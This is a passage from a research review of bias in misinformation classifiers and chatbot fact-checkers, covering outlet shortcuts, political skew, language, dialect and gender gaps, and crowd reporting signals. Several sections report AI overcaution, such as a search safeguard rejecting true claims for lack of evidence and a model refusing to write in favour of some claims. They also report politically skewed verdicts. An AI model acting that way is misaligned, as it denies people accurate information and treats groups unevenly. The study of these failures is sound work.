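When the Park team switched from outlet ratings to article-level labels, their classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 75%. They suspect that the earlier version partly relied on recognising outlets by their style. Their comparison can't show whether they are right, because the number of training articles also fell, from about 82,000 to about 565.

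Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Yesterday's News*. Their benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. The labels are still source-level and come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site whose ratings correlate well with professional ones. The researchers removed duplicate articles and masked publishers' references to themselves so that the shortcut would be harder to use.

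The researchers scored their classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. It got 0.46 at telling reliable publishers' articles from unreliable ones. When they retrained it to name the publisher instead, it got only 0.18, so recognising outlets can't explain all of its success. The score normally dropped by 0.10 on publishers absent from the training data, but it dropped by about 0.5 when the training data included only the most prolific publisher of each type. Most datasets in this field have few publishers, so classifiers trained on them probably rely more on recognising outlets.

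The classifier performed worse on publishers whose political leaning was missing from its training data. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained it on centrist and right-leaning publishers and tested it on left-leaning ones, its score fell by 0.19. When they trained it on centrist and left-leaning publishers and tested it on right-leaning ones, its score fell by 0.37, to 0.19.

Even with every leaning in the training data, the errors were uneven. These estimates adjust for other differences between publishers:

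| Publisher's leaning | Articles from reliable publishers wrongly flagged | Articles from questionable publishers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 14% | 54% |
| Centre | 7% | 54% |
| Right | 21% | 69% |

Each column covers only one kind of publisher, so a difference in base rates can't explain this pattern as it explained the accuracy gap in the Park study. The program was worse at telling reliable right-leaning publishers from unreliable ones, although its training data contained far more unreliable publishers from the right than from the left. If it had simply been stricter with the right, it would have missed fewer of the unreliable publishers there. Of the studies of older classifiers covered here, this one gives the strongest evidence that the errors were uneven.

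The labels, which are based on publisher ratings, are again the weak point. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles and found 30 that were probably or certainly not credible. Of these, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy publishers, so a publisher's rating does help predict whether an article is credible. But most of the articles they read from such publishers were probably acceptable, so a classifier may have been right to accept one of them even though it was counted as an error.

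A classifier can also use a speaker's party as a shortcut. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) uses 3,547 fact-checked political statements, in which 62% of the Republican statements and 44% of the Democratic ones are false. A classifier that labelled every Republican statement false and every Democratic one true would be right 59% of the time, compared with 54% if it labelled every statement false. Training on such data therefore rewards a classifier for relying on party. The proportions depend on which statements the fact-checkers picked.

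### Whether chatbots repeat the pattern

A chatbot's training text includes a lot about which outlets and people have good reputations. Verhoeven and colleagues gave the openings of 28,000 articles to two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek's model scored 0.52 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the trained classifier. The models' written steps often mentioned the reputation of publishers and people quoted in the article. Part of the improvement may therefore come from applying the old shortcut with more knowledge of reputations. Reputation is reasonable evidence when nothing else is available, but it was a poor guide to the individual articles that the Park team checked.

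Those reputations can also be politically skewed. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with NewsGuard's. Among the sites NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models rated right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. One of the models, GPT-4o mini, rated a third of all the reliable sites unreliable.

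It is less clear whether a model's general political leaning affects its verdicts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had recent models predict votes on parliamentary motions and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. But votes express preferences, so a model could lean left on policy and still judge factual claims evenly.

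*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) offers some evidence that bias at one step of fact-checking does not always affect the verdict. In the experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote passages for and against various claims, and the system used these passages to search for evidence. The model declined to write in support of some claims about Trump but wrote against the same claims. This changed which documents the system retrieved, but the final verdicts stayed much the same.

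### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who also compared notes on Republican and Democratic posts, conducted the largest study of chatbot fact-checks in actual use. In the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, they report that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true for Perplexity. Users from both parties ask more often about Republicans' posts, and both bots rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

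According to He, Horne and Nevo (2026) in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, Grok's makers set it up to give conservative answers. That makes a simple left-wing bias a less likely explanation for its ratings of Republican posts, much as Republican panellists' ratings did in the study of Twitter suspensions. But it doesn't show how often either bot is wrong about accurate posts from each side. Users also chose which posts to ask about, so the rated posts aren't a fair sample of what either party posts.

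The researchers compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so the bots fell short of that benchmark by about 6 to 10 points. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better and did not fall significantly short of the benchmark, so the public bot's weaker result isn't due to a limit of the underlying technology. A hundred posts are too few to compare Grok's errors on Republican and Democratic posts with any precision.

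The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Republicans and Democrats favour different bots, so some of them will get opposite answers when they ask about the same post.

### Evidence that includes the answer

Early chatbots were especially bad at recognising accurate news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected people's judgement of headlines. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. It called the rest false or left them undecided. The fact-checks did not reliably help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

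Newer bots call posts true or false more readily. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok called 40% of the 24,439 posts users asked it about true, 38% false, and most of the rest mixed.

Access to evidence makes a large difference to how well language models check facts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models thousands of claims that PolitiFact had already checked and asked for PolitiFact's verdict on its six-grade scale. Calling a "mostly true" claim "half true" counted as an error. They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each grade equally. Without help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Where reasoning helped, it added only 0.06 on average, and it lowered one model's score by 0.03. Web search added 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but didn't help Google's Gemini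 models, which hardly ever cited a source.

The researchers then supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, and the best score rose to 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the exact claim was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the right answer and copy it. The GPT models could also find PolitiFact's verdicts through web search. Without the database, 44% to 46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

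The experiment shows that chatbots can pass on a fact-checker's work quickly and fairly reliably. It provides little evidence about how they handle claims that nobody has checked. Any political slant in how PolitiFact chooses or grades claims would also carry over to the chatbot, just as NewsGuard's ratings carried over to the classifiers in 2022.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tended to prefer left-leaning sources when countering political misinformation. The GPT models in the 2025 study by DeVerna and colleagues also cited mostly left-leaning sources, though these generally had high NewsGuard ratings. That study measured a site's leaning by which party's supporters shared it on Twitter. A site can have a mostly Democratic audience and still be accurate, so the citations alone don't show that the verdicts were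 biased. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

### Chatbots configured to take a side

He and colleagues built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot from the same model, GPT-5.1. They restricted each bot's searches to outlets on its own side and instructed it to reflect that side's principles. Both also had to cite one or two fact-checking sites, such as Snopes, where possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, questioned a bot about each, and rated the headlines again.

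The left bot gave the correct verdict on 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, depending on the experiment. The right bot was correct on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. The bots differed in both their sources and their instructions, so it isn't clear which difference made the right bot less accurate. The figures also combine headlines that favour Democrats with headlines that favour Republicans, so they don't show whether either bot was more likely to call a headline false if it favoured the opposing party.

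People believed the bots' verdicts whether or not the verdicts were right. On a five-point scale, a correct "true" verdict raised trust in a true headline by about one point, and a wrong "false" verdict lowered it by about as much. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust in it by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other.

A mismatch between the bot's politics and the participant's had little effect, except that trust in true headlines from the opposing side rose less when an opposing bot confirmed them. *@Grok Is This True?* found a sharper divide in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The two studies may differ because participants in the other one saw lists of typical outlets rather than a famous brand.

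In their second experiment, He and colleagues let participants pick a bot after reading these lists. 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left bot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right bot. Conservatives were thus the most likely to choose the bot that made more mistakes about true headlines.

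## Uneven errors by language, dialect, gender and topic

Classifiers can make more mistakes in some languages and dialects, for speakers of one gender, or on particular topics. These mistakes harm a group through over-flagging, when the classifier flags the group's accurate or harmless posts, and under-protection, when it misses falsehoods that reach or target the group. A group can suffer from both at once, and a change that reduces one can increase the other.

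### Fact-checking in 30 languages

*Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection* (2024) found that 83% of research papers on the subject from 2016 to 2023 dealt with a single high-resource language, meaning one with plenty of digital text and labelled examples to train on. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had already judged. They asked five language models to call each claim true or false, or to answer "no verdict". The models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

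| Model | No verdict | Accuracy of verdicts given | Accuracy on claims stated as facts | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinions | Share of all claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 65% | 79% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% | 77% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 45% | 57% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 43% | 61% | 34% |

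The last column follows from the first two. The published accuracy must exclude refusals, since GPT-4o declined to judge 43% of the claims and so couldn't have been right about 73% of all claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it answered, but it labelled fewer claims correctly overall than the older GPT-3.5.

Declining to judge a claim is often the right response when a model doesn't know, and it is better than calling an accurate claim false. But it leaves the claim unlabelled. Suppose a chatbot gets 75% of its verdicts right in each of two languages, but declines to judge 20% of claims in the first and 60% in the second. Comparing only the accuracy of its verdicts would miss that it correctly labels 60% of all claims in the first language and 30% in the second.

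GPT-3.5's error rate was 50% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, compared with 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. These figures don't isolate the effect of language, because each language had different claims, which local fact-checkers had chosen and graded on their own scales. Saju and colleagues therefore adjusted for several features of the claims, including their age, style and the fact-checkers' verdict. Compared with English, the odds of a correct answer were still 0.43 times as high in Arabic and 0.58 times as high in Polish.

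All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions. The latter include checkable claims, such as one that Bernie Sanders's health plan would let Republican governors take away people's insurance. The researchers suspect that models respond to tone and plausibility when they lack knowledge. If so, they are more likely to miss a falsehood written in a dry, factual style. Another possible explanation is that more of the opinion-style claims were false, so any model inclined to answer "false" would score better on them. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

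Developers have since released much stronger models, and newer research has a cleaner design. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured how often a model rated a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The two smallest models accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. One of them, Llama-3B, scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, while Qwen-32B did nearly as well in the other languages as in English. Size didn't always help, though, as DeepSeek's 67B model scored 0.875 in English and only 0.642 in Arabic.

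Some of the smaller models' failures were not due to missing knowledge. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Llama-3B's internal activity, and it separated true from false Arabic claims with a score of 0.871, although the model's own answers were close to chance. Shifting and rotating the models' internal activity to match the pattern for English closed 75% of the language gap on average across the eight models.

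The experiment used a translated set of general facts and created false versions by swapping in a wrong answer. It therefore shows that some larger models can judge the same facts similarly well in several major languages. It provides little evidence about rumours that circulate in only one language, or about languages with far less training text.

Dari, the main language of Afghanistan, has tens of millions of speakers, but there was no labelled collection of Dari misinformation until *DariMis* (2026) provided one, with 9,224 YouTube videos. Improving how the classifier took in the text raised the share of misinformation it caught from 60% to 67%, so it still missed a third. *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) now makes broader tests possible with fact-checked material in 57 languages.

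### When there is little evidence to find

A chatbot that searches the web depends less on its memory and more on what others have published. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models good evidence on 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian, then corrupted it. Misleading edits cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 80% to 17% in English. Losses were larger in languages with fewer resources. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English made up much, but not all, of the difference.

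Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, studied a related problem: whether chatbots will write articles promoting false claims. They started with 440 requests based on real-world falsehoods from eight regions, translated them into eight languages, and adapted them to 195 countries. They then tested two safeguards.

One was Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for screening requests to a chatbot. Its third version flagged 43% of the requests in English, 50% in Urdu and 9% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. The low Igbo figure clearly shows under-protection, at least for this task, which involved requests for falsehoods rather than posts containing them. The high Urdu figure is harder to interpret because the test included only requests that the classifier should have flagged. It could mean that the classifier detects such requests better in Urdu or that it tends to flag anything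 written in Urdu. Many requests in every language also got through because they didn't fit the classifier's categories of harm. For example, a false story about a fall in full-time jobs doesn't count as defamation.

The other safeguard searched the web, fetched five documents, and used a model to check whether they supported the claim. For claims about a region, it often worked best when it searched in that region's language. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States and remained low in Igbo. The search step cut the writing of false articles by up to 53%.

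The system also turned down many of the requests that the researchers based on accurate claims. It tended to treat a lack of confirmation as a sign of falsehood, so a true claim from a place with little online journalism can look false because nobody has written about it. Allowing the system to answer "not enough evidence" would avoid that false positive but leave the claim unlabelled.

### Health, breaking news and local disputes

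Topics also differ in how much evidence exists and how quickly the right answer changes. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of claims about health and pandemics and 37% of those about the economy and environment. One likely reason is that many health rumours, such as the one about pricking a stroke patient's finger, circulate for years while the medical evidence changes little, whereas a true statement about unemployment may become false within months.

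Health advice can change within weeks during a new epidemic, so a label that was correct when applied may later mark an accurate post as misinformation. Existing research also covers few languages. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, 72% of which used only English text.

They also describe experiments in which researchers trained a classifier in one language and used it in another. This worked well between Arabic and Chinese, because both sets of claims were about COVID-19, and badly between English and Polish, where the claims came from different contexts. Apparent gaps between languages may therefore be partly due to differences in topic.

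When news is breaking, the evidence needed to check a claim may not exist yet. Saju and colleagues cite estimates that a post can reach peak visibility within 72 seconds and get 95% of its views within a day, and that about 110,000 fact-checks are done worldwide each year, or roughly 300 a day. In the first few hours, a program that searches for evidence may find nothing, or only early reports that later turn out to be wrong. If it treats unconfirmed claims as false, it will flag accurate eyewitness posts, but if it accepts them, it will let rumours through. If it waits, most readers will see the post before any label appears.

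GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more accurate on claims made after their training data ended. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 80% on these claims and 66% on earlier ones. This is weak evidence that models can handle breaking news, because a recent claim may be about an old event, companies may have updated the models after the official cut-off date, and most of the older claims came from a different dataset.

Local disputes raise a different problem, because waiting may not make them easier to check. Whether a town council secretly sold a piece of land has a fixed answer, but the only evidence could be a paper record or the memories of a few residents. A model can't retrieve that evidence if nobody has put it online, even if it processes the language perfectly.

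### The same statement from a man and a woman

Researchers can test for gender bias by keeping a claim the same and changing only the description of the person making it. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, did this with 8,243 political statements from the LIAR collection. They wrote three versions of each speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman", and left out statements that revealed the speaker's gender in other ways. Six models each judged every version five times.

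Depending on the model, the verdict on 9.8% to 35.1% of statements varied across the three versions, in which the speaker's gender was unstated, male or female. For 6.5% to 23.6% of statements, the verdict differed between the male and female versions. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted the false claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves when it was attributed to a "Male Judge", but rejected it when it was attributed to a "Judge" or a "Female Judge".

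These figures probably overstate the effect of gender, because some verdicts might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. The models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and the researchers report no test in which a model judged the same prompt twice.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should go both ways about equally often. Llama-3.2 3B gave different verdicts to the male and female versions of 23.6% of statements. It called about 12.9% false only when the speaker was male and about 10.7% false only when the speaker was female, a net difference of 2.2 points. Two other models called statements false more often when the speaker was male, by 2.3 points, and two did so when the speaker was female, by less than one point. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference. A model that calls men's statements false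 more often is more likely to flag accurate statements by men and to miss false statements by women.

GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to react to any mention of gender. For 7.4% of statements, it gave the neutral version a different verdict from the one it gave both gendered versions. The male version was the exception for 3.0% of statements and the female version for 3.5%. Randomness alone would make these shares about equal. But "Male Judge" is an unusual phrase, so the model may have been reacting to the odd wording. The results are good evidence that irrelevant details can affect a verdict when a model has no evidence to consult, and they show no consistent bias against either gender. The experiment did not test whether models miss more falsehoods about women than about men.

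### Dialect

The best evidence of bias against a dialect comes from studies of software that detects toxic language (insults, threats and hate speech). African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, has its own grammar, which allows sentences such as "She at the library studying".

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on how the bias arises. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software. People labelling training data rated tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers then learned to associate the dialect with toxicity, and tweets in it were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, which suggests that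 part of the problem was their unfamiliarity with the dialect. Another team trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared 10,000 tweets in African American English with 10,000 in standard American English and found that one older model scored the African American English tweets 1.8 times as toxic on average. However, the tweets were on different subjects and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what the tweets said.

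Researchers have studied the effect of dialect much less in misinformation detection. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark for it, using grammatical rules to rewrite existing disinformation test items into 50 dialects of English. This produced 195,000 samples, which were used to test 16 detectors. *DIA-HARM* reports that detectors performed worse on human-written content in dialect. But text rewritten by a program may differ from what speakers of a dialect would write, and a drop in overall performance doesn't by itself mean more false positives. Researchers have largely not tested whether misinformation classifiers flag accurate posts in African American English more often than similar posts in standard English.

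Classifiers that judge writing style could plausibly make more errors on posts written in dialect. Xiao and Mayer re-ran a published detector on articles from Reuters and The New York Times after altering half of them. It couldn't tell the altered articles from the originals, but it was less likely to label Reuters articles true, apparently because of the agency's house style. *Is it Fake?* (2021), a study of South African news, reports that its model sometimes seemed to treat simple wording as a sign of fakery, which may explain why it rejected some real articles. A classifier that associates formal prose with truth would put many dialect speakers at a disadvantage. One that looks up evidence should be less likely to do so, provided it interprets the post correctly.

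### Labellers who read the same word differently

Replacing software with people doesn't remove these problems, since toxicity classifiers learned to penalise a dialect from labels that people produced. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners who work on Tamil, Swahili, North African Arabic and Quechua, including some at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. One interviewee gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognize you" in the speaker's region and "to neglect someone" in others. Labellers from different places therefore label the same post differently, and each may be right about how people in their region would read it. Standard training methods then reduce their answers to a single label.

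Labellers may also not know the language variety they are labelling. One practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they didn't understand, partly because its language-detection software was poor. Another said a large social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. These are recollections, mostly about hate speech, from people who build moderation systems, not from front-line moderators. They show how such mistakes happen, but not how often. The problem applies to misinformation too, because a labeller who misreads a post will check the wrong claim.

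According to the Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026), some platforms translate posts into English before a moderator reviews them and don't tell the moderator the original language. This lets a company cover more languages without hiring people who speak them, but the moderator can't tell what the translation lost.

### Why a remedy can make things worse

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five systems on hate speech in eleven languages, and their results show why both kinds of error matter. The harmless examples, such as posts quoting an insult to condemn it, resembled hate speech, while the hateful examples contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for three of the systems in two of the languages. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are built on language models.

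| | English: harmless posts flagged | English: hateful posts missed | Arabic: harmless posts flagged | Arabic: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

The keyword list flags hardly any Arabic posts, harmful or harmless, so it seems to treat Arabic speakers far better than English speakers when only over-flagging is measured. Qwen3Guard misses seven times as much hate speech in Arabic as in English, but it flags harmless posts at similar rates in both languages, so an audit limited to false positives would find little wrong with it.

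Making a system stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. When the researchers put common words back into the English keyword list, the share of hateful posts it missed fell from 61% to 46%, but the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 53% to 70%. A platform that becomes more lenient towards a dialect to stop over-flagging its speakers will miss more of the abuse or falsehoods aimed at them. PolyGuard did worse in Arabic on both measures, which suggests that it interprets Arabic less accurately, and changing its cut-off for Arabic would reduce one error but increase the other.

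The exact percentages don't apply to misinformation, and the researchers used Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard outside their intended task of screening requests to chatbots. But any classifier with an adjustable cut-off faces the same trade-off. Reducing both errors requires a system that handles the language better, and a larger model may not be enough. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard was much better than a small version at separating hateful from harmless posts in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

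Better data would help, but producing it takes people who know the language, and companies have spent most of their money elsewhere. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. A linguist who works on Quechua told them that translation software built on the language's grammar worked better than statistical software, which needs a lot of data. Google suggested that the linguist's group work for free when the group contacted the company.

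## What users' reactions reveal: reports, doubting comments and requests for checks

People who speak a language well, or who live where a rumour started, may spot a falsehood that software and distant moderators miss. Some of that knowledge reaches platforms when users report a post, express doubt in a comment or request a check. These user-response signals arrive in large numbers and cost the platform almost nothing.

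Reports, doubting comments and requests for checks differ from a lay panel's ratings because users choose what to react to. A panel's organiser chooses the posts and asks every member to rate them, so the ratings include the opinions of people who saw nothing wrong. If nobody reports a post, its readers may have believed it, doubted it without bothering to report it, or scrolled past.

### What a report is worth

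Suppose 5% of posts are false, and a typical user reports 60% of the false posts they see and 5% of the accurate ones. Out of 1,000 posts, this user would report 30 of the 50 false ones and about 48 of the 950 accurate ones. A report therefore raises the probability that a post is false from 5% to about 39%. A user is 12 times as likely to report a false post as an accurate one, so each further report multiplies the odds that the post is false by 12, if users decide independently.

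| Reports | Probability of falsehood if typical users report independently | Probability of falsehood if partisans report every post by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 39% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% |

The partisans in the last column report their opponents' posts whether or not they are true. If 5% of those posts are false, the probability that a post is false is still 5% after three of these reports. A system that treated the partisans as typical users would estimate it at 99%.

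Honest users can cause a milder version of the same error. If one person reports a post and two friends report it only because that person told them it was false, the three reports are no stronger evidence than the first alone, and the probability should stay at 39%.

### Learning whom to trust

One remedy is to estimate how reliable each user is. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, designed an algorithm called Detective that does this by comparing users' past reports with experts' verdicts on the same stories. It estimates two rates for each user: *r*, the share of false stories the user reports, and *w*, the share of accurate stories the user wrongly reports. It then combines everyone's reactions to a new story. Written as odds, the calculation is:

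odds of falsehood = starting odds × (*r*/*w* for each user who reported it) × ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *w*) for each user who saw it and didn't)

The last term treats silence as evidence. With the rates in the example, each silent viewer multiplies the odds that the story is false by about 0.42. One report and three silent viewers would leave the probability of falsehood at 4.5%, slightly below its starting value. Users ignore most of what they see, so the model includes a chance that a user never examines the story. If users examine only one story in a hundred, a report still multiplies the odds by 12, but one person's silence hardly changes them.

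Detective also has to estimate the reliability of users with short records. For example, one user may be known to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, while another is either always right or always wrong. A system that used only its best estimate for each person could follow the first user forever and never discover that the second user's reactions would settle every case. Detective avoids this by drawing each user's rates at random from the range that fits their record. It therefore sometimes acts on an unfamiliar user's report by sending the story to an expert, and uses the verdict to improve its estimate of that user's reliability.

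Tschiatschek and colleagues tested their method, Detective, in a simulation built on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. In each round, 25 new stories appeared and experts could check five. Detective chose the stories for which a check would keep the most people from seeing something false. It did nearly as well as a program given the correct labels in advance, and it remained effective when most users were "spammers" who gave the wrong answer 90% of the time. Spammers' reports are still useful because the algorithm can learn to treat them as evidence that a story is accurate.

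However, the researchers also simulated the users and their reports, and no simulated user was accurate about one political side and inaccurate about the other. The formula assumes that users' reactions to a story are independent of one another, given whether the story is true. Partisans break this assumption even if the algorithm has learned their overall rates perfectly.

Suppose that half of all posts come from each side, and that 30% of side A's posts are false, compared with 10% of side B's. Some supporters of B report everything from A and nothing from B. They report 75% of all false posts and about 44% of all accurate ones, so they look somewhat reliable. One of their reports raises the probability that a post is false from the overall 20% to 30%, which is the correct figure for a post from A. But three such reports raise it to about 56%, although the second and third add no information.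 The algorithm would count the difference in base rates three times, and so overestimate the chance that accurate posts from A are false.

An algorithm could keep separate rates for posters on each side, but it would need many more expert verdicts per user. It would also still treat the experts as correct, so a user who was right when the experts were wrong would lose influence.

### When to send a post for checking

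A platform that waits for more reports can be more confident that a post is false, but more people will see the post in the meantime. Kim, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News*, developed an algorithm called Curb to manage this trade-off. The rate at which it sends a story to fact-checkers is:

checking rate = *m* × *v* / √*q*

Here *m* is the estimated probability that the story is misinformation, based on the share of viewers who reported it, *v* is the rate at which new people are seeing it, and *q* reflects the cost of a check. If one story has a 10% chance of being false and reaches 1,000 new people an hour, *m* × *v* is 100. If another has a 60% chance of being false and reaches 100 new people an hour, *m* × *v* is 60. Curb is therefore more likely to check the first story soon, even though it is less likely to be false.

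Kim and colleagues tested Curb on records of how 46 stories spread on Twitter and 156 on the Chinese platform Weibo. In most cases, it prevented more exposure to misinformation than simpler rules, including one that waited for a fixed number of reports. But the datasets contained no reports, so the researchers generated them, assuming that 30% of viewers would report a false story and 1% would report a genuine one. Curb worked less well when they assumed fewer viewers would report false stories. The researchers also treated all users as equally reliable and assumed a fact-checker would reach a verdict instantly. The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show how much real reports would help.

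### Disbelief in the comments

Comments can provide more information than reports if software can interpret them. For *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* (2020), Jiang, Metzger and colleagues had people label 6,809 tweets responding to 18 fact-checked claims by whether the writer expressed belief, disbelief or neither. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on about 2.6 million Facebook, Twitter and YouTube comments responding to 5,303 claims that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked.

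The researchers first counted only comments posted before the fact-check appeared, to avoid measuring reactions to it. The classifier labelled 12% of comments on true claims as expressing disbelief, compared with 14% on claims that mixed truth and falsehood and 15% on false claims. It labelled 26%, 21% and 20%, respectively, as expressing belief.

The differences are in the expected direction but small. A comment that the classifier labels as disbelieving is only 1.25 times as likely on a false claim as on a true one, so it would raise a 5% probability of falsehood to about 6%. On a post with 100 comments, the classifier would label about 15 as disbelieving if the claim were false and 12 if it were true, a difference that chance could easily produce.

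Comments on true and false claims may differ more than the classifier's results suggest, because the classifier makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues set its cut-off so that false positives and false negatives would balance in the labelled sample, where 35% of tweets expressed disbelief. The published scores imply that it wrongly found disbelief in roughly a tenth of the other tweets. If it made mistakes at the same rates in the larger collection, most of the tweets it flagged there did not express disbelief, and the actual shares that did were closer to 3% for true claims and 7% for false ones. Comments might therefore be more useful for identifying false claims if the classifier were better. The sample also includes only claims that fact-checkers had thought worth checking, and readers may find it easier to distinguish false posts from ordinary ones.

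Jiang and colleagues suggest that partisanship may explain much of the disbelief in true claims, because people suspect whatever the other side says. Disbelief in false claims rose by only about 0.001 percentage points a day, but was about 5 points higher after a fact-check appeared. A program that uses comments posted after a fact-check may therefore be picking up the fact-checkers' verdict from people who have read it.

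### What people ask Grok about

A request for a check seems to express doubt more directly. *Fact-check?* examined a random sample of 47,899 verification queries that X users addressed to Grok in January and February 2026, usually by replying to a post with words such as "is this true?". The researchers dropped deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these, and judged 51.4% of those 19,042 true.

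These are Grok's own verdicts, and the public bot agrees with professional fact-checkers only a little more than half the time. On a sample of the posts, a model from Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, among the posts it could resolve. This makes it less likely that Grok was answering arbitrarily, but the two models may make the same mistakes. About 11% of the posts had disappeared before the researchers collected them. If false posts were more likely to disappear, the share of accurate posts among all those people questioned was lower than the measured share.

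A language model coded 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as not asking for verification, for example because the user was mocking the poster. Excluding these queries slightly raised the share of posts judged true, to 53.2%, so they don't explain why so many questioned posts were judged true.

About 49% of the posts these users questioned were false, but whether their doubts were better than chance depends on how many of the posts they saw were false. If only 5% were, users were about 18 times as likely to question a false post as an accurate one. If half were, their questions carried no information. The study has no comparable sample of posts that nobody questioned, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. It does show that a query alone is poor grounds for labelling a post false.

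The number of queries also gives a little information about whether a post is false. In this one-in-ten sample, posts that Grok labelled false received an average of 1.35 queries with a clear verdict, compared with 1.13 for posts it labelled true. Ranking posts by the number of queries would move false ones up slightly, but it would also favour posts with large audiences.

Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a publicly displayed note when the researchers checked, and 84.4% had no note, not even an undisplayed one. Displayed notes were more common on posts that Grok judged false (7.0%) than on those it judged true (1.6%). Part of the gap between questions and notes is unavoidable because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate.

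### Requests for a note

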